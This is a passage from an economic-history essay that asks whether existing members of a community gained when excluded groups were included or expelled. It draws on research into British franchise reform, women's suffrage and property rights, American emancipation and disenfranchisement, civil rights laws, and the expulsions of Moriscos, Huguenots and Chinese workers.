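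The old system was bad at providing such things. In 1822 Russell told the Commons how members had voted on government projects that he considered wasteful. One of the 20 members from boroughs with under 500 inhabitants had opposed them, compared with 66 of the 113 from boroughs with over 5,000. Russell was campaigning for reform and decided for himself what was wasteful, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. Between 1790 and 1890 local government's share of public spending rose from 17 to 41 per cent, and much of the increase went on sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Towns borrowed 11 million pounds in subsidised loans for sanitation between 1848 and 1870, and 84 million between 1871 and 1897.

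Spending on poor relief, by contrast, peaked at 2 per cent of national income in 1820 and was below 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. Parliament narrowed the electorate that controlled relief even as it widened the national one. Some parishes had set relief at open meetings that crowds of poor people attended. Laws of 1818–19 and 1834 gave wealthier property owners up to six votes each, and anyone who received relief lost the right to vote in municipal elections. Existing voters were willing to share power over drains, which benefited them, but they tightened their control over relief, which they paid for.

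This pattern is strong evidence against treating British reform as mainly a transfer from rich to poor, at least before the 1880s. It does not rule out the threat of revolution as a cause, and Lizzeri and Persico think that threat also played a part. Their figures also leave out some redistribution. After 1867 the law recognised trade unions and permitted strikes, which probably raised wages at employers' expense. Direct taxes rose after 1870, and transfers to the poor rose after the 1890s. The timing of the gains is also uncertain. Some historians date the surge in sanitary spending from the Act of 1867 and say small shopkeepers on the town councils had blocked it until then. If they are right, the middle-class voters of 1832 held back the public goods that reform was supposed to bring.

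Another explanation of the 1867 Act is party advantage. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed it after helping to defeat a milder Liberal bill, perhaps hoping that grateful workers would vote for them. They lost the next election, which Acemoglu and Robinson think was predictable because the electorate grew by 145 per cent in the boroughs but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong.

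In *The Political Consequences of Franchise Extension*, Berlinski and Dewan (2011) used the fact that the Act enlarged some constituencies' electorates far more than others to separate the effect of new voters from that of lasting local differences. They found no evidence that a larger extension raised support for the Liberals, though it did change how hard parties contested seats and what kind of candidate stood. The existing voters therefore did not simply hand power to the other side's supporters. The new voters may still have changed policy, since two parties that compete for the same people can both move towards them.

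The distinction between public goods and transfers is less sharp in practice than in the models. Suppose a factory owner pays 10 pounds in tax for schools and earns 15 pounds more because his workers can read. He and the workers both gain. If the same schools earn him only 4 pounds more, he loses 6. Lizzeri and Persico suggest that industrial employers needed educated workers by the late nineteenth century, while Acemoglu and Robinson count the schools as part of the redistribution that followed reform. Both may be right, if some taxpayers gained more from the schools than they paid and others gained less.

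### Whether men could speak for women

None of the first three Reform Acts gave women a parliamentary vote. James Mill, a philosopher who favoured a much wider vote for men, had defended their exclusion in his *Essay on Government* (1820). He argued that people with power over others will use it to take what they want unless something stops them, so the community needs representatives to check its rulers, and the people who choose those representatives must have the same interests as the community. But he thought a state could deny the vote to anyone whose interests were "indisputably included" in those of other people. He thought this covered children, whose parents would look after them, and almost all women, whose interests he considered included in those of their fathers or husbands. He thought the argument might even cover men under forty, since most older men had sons and cared about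 them.

William Thompson, an Irish political economist, replied in *Appeal of One Half the Human Race* (1825), and credited many of its ideas to the writer Anna Wheeler. He first objected that many women had no living father or husband, so there was nobody whose interests could include theirs. He added that adult daughters had lives and interests separate from their fathers'.

His argument about wives used Mill's own premise that people with unchecked power always abuse it. English law gave a husband control of his wife's property, earnings and children, so by that premise husbands would abuse their power too. Mill had refused to rely on kings being kind, and he had given no reason to treat husbands differently.

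Thompson also denied that identical interests would justify excluding women from the vote. If a husband and wife wanted the same things, her vote would not harm him, and she could just as reasonably vote for both of them. He thought women could not be sure of equal civil rights without equal political rights.

Mill's test is more useful when applied to one decision at a time. People can speak for others fairly safely when the same policy is best for both and the speakers know it. Rich Londoners could vote for sewers on behalf of the poor because they caught the same cholera. They were much less trustworthy on poor relief, which they paid for and the poor received. Husbands and wives both wanted clean water and a healthy child, but their interests conflicted over who should control the wife's wages, so sharing a household is much weaker evidence of shared interests than Mill needed.

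### Property rights for wives

Yet men extended married women's rights long before women could vote. Under the common law that England and the United States shared, a single woman could own property and make contracts, but when she married, her legal rights passed to her husband. In *Women's Liberation*, Doepke and Tertilt (2009) ask why legislatures elected only by men gave married women these rights back.

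In 1839 England let courts award mothers custody of children under seven, and in 1857 it allowed divorce without an act of the Church or Parliament. It passed its first Married Women's Property Act in 1870 and extended it in 1882. Maine had let wives own separate property in 1844, and New York followed in 1848. By the end of the century husbands and wives had nearly equal rights in these areas. Women gained these private-law rights decades before they gained political membership.

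Doepke and Tertilt's explanation is that a man's interest in his own wife's rights differs from his interest in the rights of other men's wives. He gains nothing when his own wife can bargain with him on better terms. But he also has children, and he may gain from other women's rights in two ways.

A father wants his daughters to have a strong position against their future husbands, and he wants all his children to marry well-educated people. The model assumes that mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare, so a mother with more say at home spends more on schooling. A man therefore benefits when the mothers of his future sons-in-law and daughters-in-law have rights. A law cannot give rights to every wife except his own, so he has to weigh his loss of power at home against these gains.

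When women gain rights, wives benefit directly, while men lose some control as husbands but gain as fathers. When schooling brings little return, men's loss is larger than their gain, and they vote to keep their power. As education becomes more valuable in industry, parents have fewer children and educate them longer, and men's gain grows. Past a certain point, men vote for women's rights.

The evidence from American states is suggestive. States with more people in towns, more schooling for girls and richer households changed their laws earlier, and women's rights were associated with lower birth rates. More women worked in the states without the new laws, and as late as 1920 only 5 per cent of married American women were in the labour force. This counts against the rival explanation that wives had gone out to work and employers or husbands wanted them to control their own wages. Doepke and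 Tertilt also found that newspaper editorials and parliamentary debates shifted from the rights of husbands towards the needs of children.

These are correlations, and a man who favoured reform for other reasons could have talked about children because it was persuasive. In the model, men grant the reform, while many historians emphasise the women who campaigned for it. Both accounts could be true, since a campaign is more likely to succeed when its audience stands to gain.

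The history gives some support to both Mill and Thompson. Men did sometimes legislate for women they loved, as Mill expected. But according to Doepke and Tertilt, they did so only once it suited them as fathers, and women had lived without property rights for centuries before that. The laws also shifted power from husbands to wives, which would have had little point if a wife's interests were already safe with her husband, as Mill claimed.

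### Votes for women and their results

The threat of revolution is a poor explanation for women's suffrage. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson do not think this seriously threatened the state. They attribute women's suffrage mostly to changing social values, and argue that the elite lost little by it because it did not shift power from rich to poor.

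The effects of women's suffrage are easier to measure in the United States, because some states gave women the vote decades before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it nationally in 1920. (Southern states still kept most Black women, like Black men, from voting.) Researchers can compare what changed in a state after women began to vote with what happened in states where they could not yet vote.

Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) examines how women's suffrage affected child survival in the United States. Scientists had recently established that bacteria cause many diseases, so teaching people simple hygiene could now save children. After suffrage laws passed, legislators quickly changed how they voted, and local spending on public health rose sharply, which helped fund door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell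 by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide.

States that gave women the vote may have been more interested in social reform anyway. Miller's results make it hard to attribute all the changes to that, because they came suddenly after the suffrage laws passed, and deaths fell only from infectious childhood diseases that hygiene could prevent. A general improvement in living conditions would probably have reduced deaths from other causes too.

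The finding is also the nearest thing to a direct test of Mill's claim. If men had already been voting for women's interests, adding women to the electorate should have changed very little. Instead, spending on children's health changed almost at once, even though fathers' and mothers' interests should have been closest on that subject. Men may have cared less about it, or politicians may not have thought it would win men's votes, but in either case men's votes had not protected women's interests.

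Men probably shared in most of the benefit of the lower death rate, since a father also gains when his child lives. But some taxpayers had no children, and men could have voted for the same spending earlier and had not. Judged by what they had been willing to pay for, some men were worse off.

*Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?* (Lott and Kenny, 1999) looked at whole state budgets from 1870 to 1940 and found that states' spending and revenue rose immediately after women got the vote. The effect grew over time as more women voted. Members of Congress from those states also voted more liberally. These results count against the view that women's votes had little effect on public spending.

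These findings do not show whether men gained. Lizzeri and Persico cite the study as evidence that women's suffrage increased spending on public goods, in line with their own theory. Lott and Kenny stress another possibility, that women wanted the government to redistribute money and insure them against misfortune because they had lower incomes and feared poverty after divorce. Spending on clean milk and payments to deserted mothers both count as growth in government. Clean milk can benefit nearly every family, while the payments mainly benefit the mothers who receive them, although a father might be glad that his daughter could receive one if she needed it.

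Existing voters also seem to have considered how much new voters would dilute their power. In later work that Lizzeri and Persico cite, Kenny found that women got the vote earlier in American states where they made up a smaller share of the population. Men in those states gave up less of their voting power, and politicians had fewer new voters they might divert money to.

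## The American South: the end of slavery and of segregation

In 1860 slaveholders in the United States owned about 4 million people, 13 per cent of the country's population. The Civil War of 1861–65 freed them, and constitutional amendments then made them citizens and gave the men the vote. Between 1870 and 1910 eleven Southern states passed laws to keep Black men from voting. Federal laws of the 1960s gave Black Southerners an effective vote again and ended legal segregation.

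The conflict of interests was sharpest over slavery. A slaveholder lived on the difference between what enslaved people produced and what he spent on them, and emancipation took that income away with little to replace it. By contrast, when American states gave wives property rights, a man lost some control as a husband but could gain as a father.

### The costs that nobody paid

Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, argue that the economic effect of emancipation should be measured by economic surplus rather than output. Surplus is the value of what people produce minus everything it costs to produce it, and they include the costs that slavery imposed on enslaved people and that no owner paid. Measuring only output can make emancipation look like a moral gain that came at the expense of production, because Southern farms produced about a third less in 1880 than in 1860.

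Much of the fall in output after emancipation was a sign of the harm slavery had done to enslaved people. Freed men worked 15 to 20 per cent fewer hours than before, and freed women 40 to 55 per cent fewer. The women spent much of that time on their own homes and children, which output statistics do not count. Slaveholders had made many people work in gangs, closely driven teams that produced more cotton per person. After the war, most freed people refused gang work even though it paid about two and a half times the ordinary wage.

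For one person, in dollars a year, the central calculation runs as follows.

1. On free Southern farms, labour earned about 40 dollars for each man, woman and child.
2. An enslaved person produced about 60 dollars. The owner spent 30 of this on the person's keep and took the other 30.
3. Emancipation therefore reduced output by 20 dollars.
4. It also reduced costs. A free person accepts 40 dollars for the work, so the model treats 40 as what the work costs them. Enslavement cost them 420, so costs fell by 380.
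5. The surplus rose by 380 minus 20, or 360 dollars. For 4 million people that is 1.44 billion dollars, or 35 per cent of the national product in 1860.

The figure of 420 dollars comes from research on how much extra pay people demand for dangerous work. Suppose 100 workers each accept an extra 1 per cent risk of dying in a year, in return for extra pay of one and a half times their annual income. On average one of them dies, and together they receive 150 years' income, so economists put the "value of a statistical life" at 150 times annual income. For an income of 40 dollars a year, that is 6,000 dollars, on which a year's interest at 7 per cent is 420 dollars. Hornbeck and Logan argue that people would often risk death to escape slavery, though they do not equate the two, and they cite formerly enslaved people who said they would rather die than go back.

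Other ways of valuing the cost give very different totals.

| Basis for the cost of enslavement | Yearly cost to each person (dollars) | Gain as a share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang work | 100 | 3.8% |
| Extra pay for gang work, plus the value of non-working time | 180 | 12% |
| Value of life at 100 times farm income | 280 | 21% |
| Value of life at 150 times farm income | 420 | 35% |
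| Value of life at 200 times farm income | 560 | 48% |
| Value of life at 150 times average national income | 1,365 | 125% |

The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain. Studies of dangerous jobs measure what people want for taking small risks, and applying them to the loss of all control over one's life is a large extrapolation. But we don't need that extrapolation to tell whether there was a gain. Ending slavery raised the surplus as long as enslavement cost a person more than the 60 dollars they produced, and the estimate based only on wages for gang work is 100 dollars. That lowest estimate leaves out violence, the sale of family members and every hour outside work. Even so, the resulting gain exceeds one well-known estimate of the whole railway network's value to the economy by 1890.

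DeLong (2023), in *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?*, points out that this total is what freed people gained minus what slaveholders lost. On the central figures, an enslaved person received 30 dollars and bore costs of 420, so freedom was worth 390 dollars a year to them. On the lowest estimate, the freed person gained 70 dollars. The slaveholder lost 30 dollars in both cases and does not gain in any version of the calculation.

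The result also bears on the premise that exclusion harms incumbents. Slavery was enormously wasteful. Hornbeck and Logan calculate that slaveholders' gains equalled only 7 per cent of the costs they imposed, and that 86 per cent of those costs benefited nobody. But almost all of this waste fell on enslaved people, so slaveholders had no selfish reason to stop it.

Compensation can sometimes turn an overall gain into a gain for everyone, but freed people could not have paid it. If each had paid the former owner 30 dollars a year out of an income of 40, they would have had 10 left, a third of what they had lived on as slaves. Most of their gain was freedom from coercion, which they could not turn into money. Slaveholders could not have paid free people enough to accept slavery either. Which side would have had to buy out the other depends on who owned the labour to begin with, a moral question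 that cannot be settled by adding up gains and losses.

### Whether the wider economy gained

*The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) estimates how ending slavery would have affected the whole population, using a county-by-county model of the American economy in 1860. In the model, free workers choose where to live, what job to do and how hard to work, while slaveholders make those choices for enslaved workers to maximise profit. Allen, Chen and Naidu then remove slavery from the model, so that everyone makes these choices for themselves.

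The enslaved gain as much from emancipation as they would from a wage rise of about 1,200 per cent. Choosing how hard to work is worth a rise of 361 per cent, keeping their own earnings a further 81 per cent, and choosing their place and occupation another 55 per cent. These gains multiply to give the total. Slaveholders' profits disappear. Free workers lose 0.7 per cent, because freed people move to the more attractive places and jobs and push down wages there.

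Emancipation raises national output by 9.1 per cent in Allen and colleagues' model, whereas Hornbeck and Logan find that output falls. The results differ mainly because of where freed people go. Hornbeck and Logan assume that they earn what free Southern farm workers earned. Allen and colleagues let them move to the North and into manufacturing and services, which grow by more than a fifth while Southern farming shrinks by 29 per cent. Many freed people could not make such moves. The model predicts the real movement of Black people between places only after allowing for where they had lived before the war, which suggests that violence, restrictive laws or family ties kept many where they were. The 9.1 per cent is better read as what emancipation could have added if freed people had been able to move as freely as anyone else.

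White landowners who held no slaves may have stood to gain from abolition. Bleakley and Rhode (2022), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, compared land on either side of the border between free and slave states in 1860. Land on the slave side was similar but cheaper, and fewer people lived on it and farmed it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that abolition was costly for landowners. But a comparison at the border cannot show the effect of freeing a third of the South's population, and land prices in the main cotton states fell by 60 per cent after the war.

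### What slaveholders lost

Only about a fifth of white Southern households owned slaves, yet enslaved people made up about half of the region's wealth. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, report that between 1860 and 1870 the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 per cent at the median and by 75 per cent at the ninetieth percentile. Since the median household owned no slaves, its loss must have come from the war and the fall in land prices. To isolate the effect of emancipation, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson compared households that had been equally rich in 1860 and found that those with a larger share of their wealth in slaves lost substantially more.

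The losses did not last. In the published version of the study, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) find that slaveholders' sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900 with the sons of equally rich families that had owned fewer slaves, and that the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Inherited skill does not seem to explain the recovery, because running gangs of enslaved workers was poor training for dealing with tenant farmers, and sons recovered in towns as well as on plantations. Connections probably mattered more, since the sons married into other former slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less.

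Slaveholding families caught up with other white Southerners, but the whole region lagged behind the North for another century, so their recovery does not show that they gained from emancipation. Their connections may also have helped them lobby for laws that gave landowners first claim on tenants' crops, punished "vagrancy" and stopped employers from luring workers away. Such laws restored part of former slaveholders' old income at freed people's expense.

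A negotiated end to slavery might have served slaveholders better than the war did. Britain had paid slaveholders 20 million pounds when it abolished slavery in its empire. In the United States, the owners' claim came to about 2.7 billion dollars in 1860, more than half a year's national product. Moderate abolitionists proposed compensation many times, but Southerners refused, perhaps to hold out for a better price. The North probably underestimated what a war would cost. As with Rome and its Italian allies, many people died before the two sides reached a settlement that they could have negotiated.

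Any such deal would have compensated the people who had done the harm. Freed people received almost nothing. Hornbeck and Logan estimate that giving forty acres to every freed family would have cost about 15 per cent of one year's national product, but the government dropped the idea in 1866. The lack of land had lasting effects. Collins and Holtkamp (2025) followed men who owned no property in 1870 and found that Black men became owners far more slowly than white men, especially in the cotton counties. If the Black men had become owners at the same rate as the white men, the racial gap in home ownership would have been small by 1900.

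### The vote won and withdrawn

For a few years freed people also had political membership. In 1868 Black members held 74 of the 128 seats in South Carolina's legislature, and in 1876 about three-quarters of eligible Black men voted in South Carolina and Louisiana. They used their votes largely to get schools, which Republican officials paid for with property taxes.

*Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) finds that Black people advanced further where the federal government enforced civil rights more strictly, and that this advantage lasted at least into the early twentieth century, though it was weaker in the cotton plantation zones. The paper measures enforcement by where the government stationed troops and where the Freedmen's Bureau, its agency for helping former slaves, had offices. It suggests this happened because Black political power raised local property taxes, which paid for Black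 schooling.

Fearon's gunslingers could not trust each other because there was no sheriff. Federal troops and prosecutors filled that role for freed people as long as they enforced the new amendments. The army withdrew in the 1870s, and white paramilitary groups used violence to keep Black voters from the polls. Many Black men still voted and some held office, partly because federal prosecutors kept bringing cases over electoral fraud and force. In 1894 Congress repealed the laws behind those cases. Southern states could then restrict the vote without much fear of federal intervention, mostly through literacy tests and poll taxes that people had to pay months before an election.

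Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, measures who gained and lost from these restrictions by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These counties have much the same soil, crops, labour market and racial attitudes, but one state often restricted voting before the other. If the counties diverged after a new law, the law is a likely cause. As a check, he also compared border counties with neighbours in the same state, where the law was the same, and found no difference.

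Each poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8 to 22 per cent. The number of teachers per child fell by 10 to 23 per cent in Black schools but did not change significantly in white schools. The Black population fell by about 4 per cent as people left, yet the value of farmland per acre rose by about 3.5 per cent. Farm output did not clearly rise, so land values probably rose because owners expected lower costs, mainly lower taxes.

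Naidu then uses migration to estimate what the laws cost Black families. He measures how readily they moved when farm incomes were higher elsewhere, and calculates that the laws drove away as many people as a cut of at least 15 per cent in annual income would have. He puts the average landowner's gain at 12 per cent.

These percentages are of very different sums. In the border counties, the landowners' gain comes to about 48 million dollars of land wealth, or about 3 million dollars a year at his interest rate of 6 per cent. He estimates that Black workers lost 19 to 52 million dollars in annual earnings. This estimate is too high because he counts every Black resident as a worker, but even a third of the lower figure would be twice the landowners' annual gain. Taking the vote away seems to have destroyed much more than it transferred, just as slavery had.

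The estimate of the landowners' gain is less certain than the estimate of the effect on Black schools. When Naidu uses all Southern counties instead of only those on state borders, the effect on land values is about half as large and no longer statistically significant, while the effect on Black schools holds in both samples. Poor white people seem to have gained little. Their schools did not improve, and the poll taxes and literacy tests kept some of them from voting too.

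If these results are right, the landowners who wanted Black men off the electoral rolls understood their own interests, since they paid property taxes for schools that other people's children attended. The model in which the British elite extends the vote to avert revolution assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. Southern landowners could do so once federal enforcement ended, and they profited from it.

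### Civil rights in the 1960s

Most of this system lasted until the 1960s. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned segregation in restaurants, hotels and other public places and prohibited employers from discriminating by race. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in the states that had used them to keep Black people from voting.

The economic historian Gavin Wright argues in *Sharing the Prize* (2013) that these laws benefited white Southerners as well as Black Southerners. Black workers entered the South Carolina textile mills, which had reserved nearly all production jobs for white people, and Black incomes in the South rose relative to white incomes. From the 1970s, more Black Americans moved to the South than left it. White incomes also kept growing. Wright finds that business generally improved at desegregated shops and restaurants, although many merchants had feared losing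 white customers.

A law requiring every restaurant to serve Black customers could bring owners more business, even if each had avoided serving them for fear of losing white customers to a rival. Suppose a town has two restaurants with 100 white customers each, and 60 Black residents would eat out if anyone served them. If only one restaurant serves them, it gains 60 customers but loses 80 white customers to its rival, leaving it with 80. If the law requires both to serve them, white customers have no segregated restaurant to switch to. If they all keep eating out and the new customers divide evenly, each restaurant will have 130 customers.

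The white diners who wanted segregation lose something in this example, though it is debatable whether their loss should count. An economist who measures gains by what people want has to include it, while many moral philosophers would give no weight to a wish to keep others out. It is much easier to show that both groups gained if such wishes do not count.

Wright gives persuasive evidence that desegregation did not bring the economic harm its opponents predicted. It is harder to say how much of white Southerners' economic gain it caused, because Southern incomes had been catching up with the rest of the country since about 1940. Federal law also covered the whole region, so after 1964 there was no segregated part of the South to use as a comparison.

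A better comparison is available for the vote, because only some Southern states had literacy tests to give up. In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2014) compared these states with Southern states that had none. Within each group, they checked whether turnout and state funding had risen more in counties with larger Black populations than in other counties. In the states that had to drop their tests, both rose more in these counties than in similar counties elsewhere in the South.

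State politicians moved resources towards Black Southerners when they regained the vote, roughly the reverse of what Naidu found after they lost it. With a fixed budget, more state aid for some counties means less for others, so mostly white counties probably lost some. White residents of the counties that gained may have benefited, if the money paid for roads or hospitals that everyone used. The finding therefore supports the claim that votes bring material gains to newcomers, but it provides little evidence about whether incumbents as a whole gained.

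### Better doctors and displaced ones

The largest gain claimed for everyone comes from better use of talent. White men made up 94 per cent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 per cent in 2010. In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) assume that women and Black men were born with as much aptitude for these professions as white men. If so, many people who would have made good doctors in 1960 were doing something else.

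In the model used in "The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth", people are good at different things and would choose the work that suits them best, but discrimination by employers, barriers to education and social expectations push some of them elsewhere. The model uses pay and the mix of people in each occupation to estimate how strong these obstacles were in each decade, and how much poorer the country would have been if they had stayed as they were in 1960. Across different versions of the model, better use of talent accounts for 20 to 40 per cent of the growth in output per person between 1960 and 2010.

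If a town of 1,000 adults needs 20 doctors and allows only half its adults to train, it has to take the best 4 per cent of those 500. If it opens medicine to everybody, it can take the best 2 per cent of all 1,000. Patients then get better doctors, including nearly all the patients in the favoured half. But if talent is spread evenly between the two halves, about ten of the original doctors lose their places to better ones, and they lose more from this than they gain as patients.

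The estimate covers the whole United States, where white women far outnumbered Black men and women together, so most of the gain cannot have come from the end of segregation. It also assumes equal aptitude and depends on how well the model separates barriers from personal preference. Growth in average output does not show that white men gained, since they lost protection from competition in the best-paid occupations. It does make a gain for them more plausible, because a larger economy gives people who lose out more chance of finding other work.

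### Why so many white Southerners resisted

Some white resistance was a reasonable defence of interests. A white mill worker faced less competition when his job was closed to Black applicants, and a politician whom Black voters would probably remove stood to lose his office. Social rank also creates a strict conflict of interests, since nobody can rank above a neighbour who has become an equal. A white Southerner who cared enough about rank could therefore feel worse off after 1964 even if he was richer.

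Others may have resisted because they wrongly assumed that whatever Black Southerners gained, white Southerners must lose. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2023), Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues asked 20,400 American residents about their family histories and how strongly they believed that one group gains only when another loses. This belief was weaker among people whose families had become better off, and stronger among people whose ancestors had been enslaved or had lived where slavery was common.

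People may have learned this belief from slavery because it was largely true there. Slaveholders lived on what they took from enslaved people, and after the war planters gained when they could hold wages down. Landowners in the 1890s were probably right that Black voting cost them money. Their grandchildren may still have held this belief in the 1960s, when it was much less accurate.

The survey cannot confirm this, because its respondents were Americans of the 2020s, not the white Southerners who fought desegregation. Respondents with zero-sum beliefs were also more likely to support both tighter limits on immigration and affirmative action, which gives women and racial minorities some preference in jobs and education. So the belief does not simply turn people against inclusion. Someone who thinks one group's wealth came at another's expense may conclude that justice requires giving some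 of it back.

### Mutual benefit or a just transfer

Emancipation did not benefit both sides. Slaveholders lost a great deal, most received no compensation, and they would have kept slavery if they could. But emancipation was just, and on all of Hornbeck and Logan's estimates freed people gained far more than slaveholders lost. Most of their gain was relief from harm that had profited nobody, rather than a transfer from slaveholders.

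The desegregation laws of the 1960s came much closer than abolition to benefiting white Southerners as a group, though not every one of them gained. Most white people had benefited far less from segregation than slaveholders had from slavery, so they had less to lose, and many gained from desegregation as shopkeepers, patients and employers. But the prospect of these gains had not been enough to end segregation. Where no law forbade it, shopkeepers could have served Black customers during the previous seventy years, but few did until Congress required their competitors to do the same.

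## Expulsions: what happened when groups were removed

If including a group benefits a community's other members, expelling it should harm them. Expulsions test this better than admissions do in one respect. Communities may admit people because their economies are already growing, but rulers have often expelled people for religious or racial reasons, with little regard for the economy. The victims also tended to live in particular districts or work in particular firms, so economists can compare the districts or firms that lost many people with those that lost few.

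The reversal is not exact, because an expulsion removes people's labour along with their rights, whereas Southern states took the vote from Black men but kept them as workers. Expulsions are therefore evidence about whether newcomers bring labour, knowledge and trade that incumbents could not get as cheaply elsewhere, but they provide almost no evidence about the effects of sharing votes.

### The Moriscos of Spain

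The Moriscos were Spaniards of Muslim descent whose families had been forced to become Christians. *The expulsion of the Moriscos from the Catalan Countries* (Ardit, 2009) describes how this happened in Valencia. Most Valencian Muslims lived on lords' estates, and they fought for their lords against a revolt of artisans and farmers between 1519 and 1523. The rebels baptised many of them by force, and in 1525 a board of theologians ruled that the baptisms were valid. Most of the converts went on practising Islam in private. Officials feared that they would help the Ottoman Empire, and some did work with the North African pirates who raided the coast. That danger had faded by 1609, when Philip III ordered the Moriscos' expulsion, and Ardit thinks his reasons were mainly religious. Valencia then had about 405,000 inhabitants, of whom 130,000 were Moriscos.

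Chaney and Hornbeck (2016), in *Economic Dynamics in the Malthusian Era*, studied the districts where the Moriscos had lived. Population fell sharply and total output fell too, but output per head rose. These districts did not converge with the rest until as late as 1786. On this measure, the people who farmed the land after the expulsion did better for well over a century than those who had farmed it before.

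Local records suggest why. Along the river Vernissa, three-quarters of landowners had less than about a hectare in 1593, but only 39 per cent did in 1630. On the irrigated land of the Llombai estate, cereals fell from 87 to 33 per cent of the cultivated area between 1581 and 1699, while mulberry trees, whose leaves fed silkworms, rose from 5 to 58 per cent. Ardit calls this change revolutionary because farmers who had grown food for themselves were now growing a crop for sale.

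He acknowledges that others could read the evidence differently. His main series comes from tithes, a church tax on harvests, and bidders for the right to collect them had to guess the next few years' crops. In the irrigated lands around the city of Valencia, production in the Morisco areas fell after 1609 and stayed behind that of the Christian areas until about 1720. He also cites a fall in farm prices just after the expulsion as a sign that farming had not collapsed, but prices may also have fallen because a third of the consumers had gone.

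The Christians who gained were often settlers from elsewhere. An agent resettling the Duke of Gandia's estates complained that a Morisco had felt rich with three acres, while the new settlers received twenty-three and were still dissatisfied. The lords had more to lose. History Today's *Spain's Ethnic Cleansing of the Muslim Moriscos* describes the Moriscos as valued assets to landowners. In the valley of Guadalest, people at the time lamented that only 120 Christians had replaced 1,200 Moriscos.

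### Fixed land and fewer people

The English economist Thomas Malthus described in 1798 how, because land is fixed, each additional farmer has less of it to work with and adds less to the harvest than the one before. In an invented example, an estate's yearly harvest in sacks of grain is 100 times the square root of the number of families farming it. The king then expels 36 of its 100 families.

| | Before | After |
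|---|---|---|
| Families | 100 | 64 |
| Total harvest | 1,000 | 800 |
| Harvest per family | 10 | 12.5 |
| What the last family adds to the harvest | 5 | 6.25 |

Who gains depends on who owns the land. If the families own equal plots, and those who stay take over the plots of those who leave, the income of each of the 64 remaining families rises from 10 sacks to 12.5, a total gain of 160 sacks.

Now suppose a lord owns the estate and pays each family what the last family adds to the harvest. The 64 remaining families gain 80 sacks in total, because their pay rises from 5 to 6.25 sacks each, while the lord's income falls from 500 sacks to 400. Output per family has risen by a quarter, but the lord and the remaining families are 20 sacks worse off as a group, because the expelled families had added 200 sacks to the harvest and received only 180. Valencia lay between these two cases, since lords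 collected dues from the land while settlers got larger farms. Its settlers probably gained and many of its lords probably lost, but the rise in output per head does not show whether the gains exceeded the losses.

Malthus also expected such gains to disappear. Families with 12.5 sacks can marry earlier and raise more children, and once there are 100 families again, each is back to 10 sacks. This takes about 45 years if the population grows by 1 per cent a year, and about 180 years if it grows by a quarter of 1 per cent. Chaney and Hornbeck suggest that the return was slow in the former Morisco districts partly because of extractive institutions, which let the powerful take much of what others produced. If lords took much of the extra harvest, settlers would have had less to raise children on.

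Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche (2020), in *Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l’expulsion des Morisques d’Espagne, 1610-1800*, used parish registers to compare five resettled villages with three neighbouring villages where no Moriscos had lived. In the resettled villages, people married younger, fewer stayed single and the population grew faster, much as Malthus would have predicted. But more people also moved away, and wills indicate that the resettled villages were poorer than their neighbours. Eight villages are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that ordinary settlers kept whatever gains the expulsion brought.

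Spain as a whole was not clearly Malthusian either. *Growth Recurring in Preindustrial Spain* (Prados de la Escosura, Álvarez Nogal and Santiago-Caballero) estimates output and population over nearly 600 years and finds that population and output per head tended to move together. This suggests a frontier economy, where land is plentiful and extra people do not crowd one another. A crowded mountain valley in such a country could still be Malthusian.

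### The Huguenots in Prussia

In 1685, Louis XIV revoked the edict that had protected Protestant worship in France since 1598, and about 200,000 French Protestants, known as Huguenots, fled. Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, studied the 16,000 to 20,000 who went to Brandenburg-Prussia, a state of 1.5 million people. Its ruler invited them and offered them tax relief and other privileges, so the case involves inclusion as well as expulsion.

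Hornung found that Huguenot settlement had substantial long-term effects on the productivity of Prussian textile workshops. He combined lists of the immigrants from 1700 with records of what the workshops used and produced in 1802. Skilled weavers might have chosen towns that were already good places to make cloth, so he needed differences in settlement that did not come from that choice. To isolate them, he used population losses from plague during the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. Many Huguenots settled in towns that had lost people this way, and those deaths probably had little to do with a town's prospects in textiles a century and a half later.

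Valencia was crowded, but Prussia's towns had lost people, so newcomers there did not have to compete for every house and plot. They also knew crafts, such as weaving, that local people could learn. Unlike land, a skill can be shared without leaving anyone with less of it.

This evidence concerns Prussia's gain, which need not equal France's loss. The refugees were only about 1 per cent of the French population, and many people with the same skills stayed. The economic historian Warren Scoville concluded in 1960 that the persecution was not the main cause of France's economic troubles in the following decades. Those who stayed in France may have lost little, even though the towns that took in the refugees gained a good deal.

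### Chinese workers in the American West

In 1882 the Chinese Exclusion Act barred Chinese labourers from entering the United States and Chinese residents from becoming citizens. Chinese workers then made up 12 per cent of working-age men in the western states. Supporters of the act said these workers were taking jobs from white men, and every senator and representative from the states most affected voted for it. Many business owners opposed it because they doubted they could replace the workers.

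In a 2024 working paper, *The Impact of the Chinese Exclusion Act on the Economic Development*, Long, Medici and colleagues followed counties in eight western states from 1850 to 1940. They split the counties at the median Chinese share of the population in 1880, which was 4 per cent. Chinese workers made up about 21 per cent of the labour force in counties above the median and about 3 per cent in those below it. They then compared how the two groups changed after the Act, allowing for each county's railways and mines and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year.

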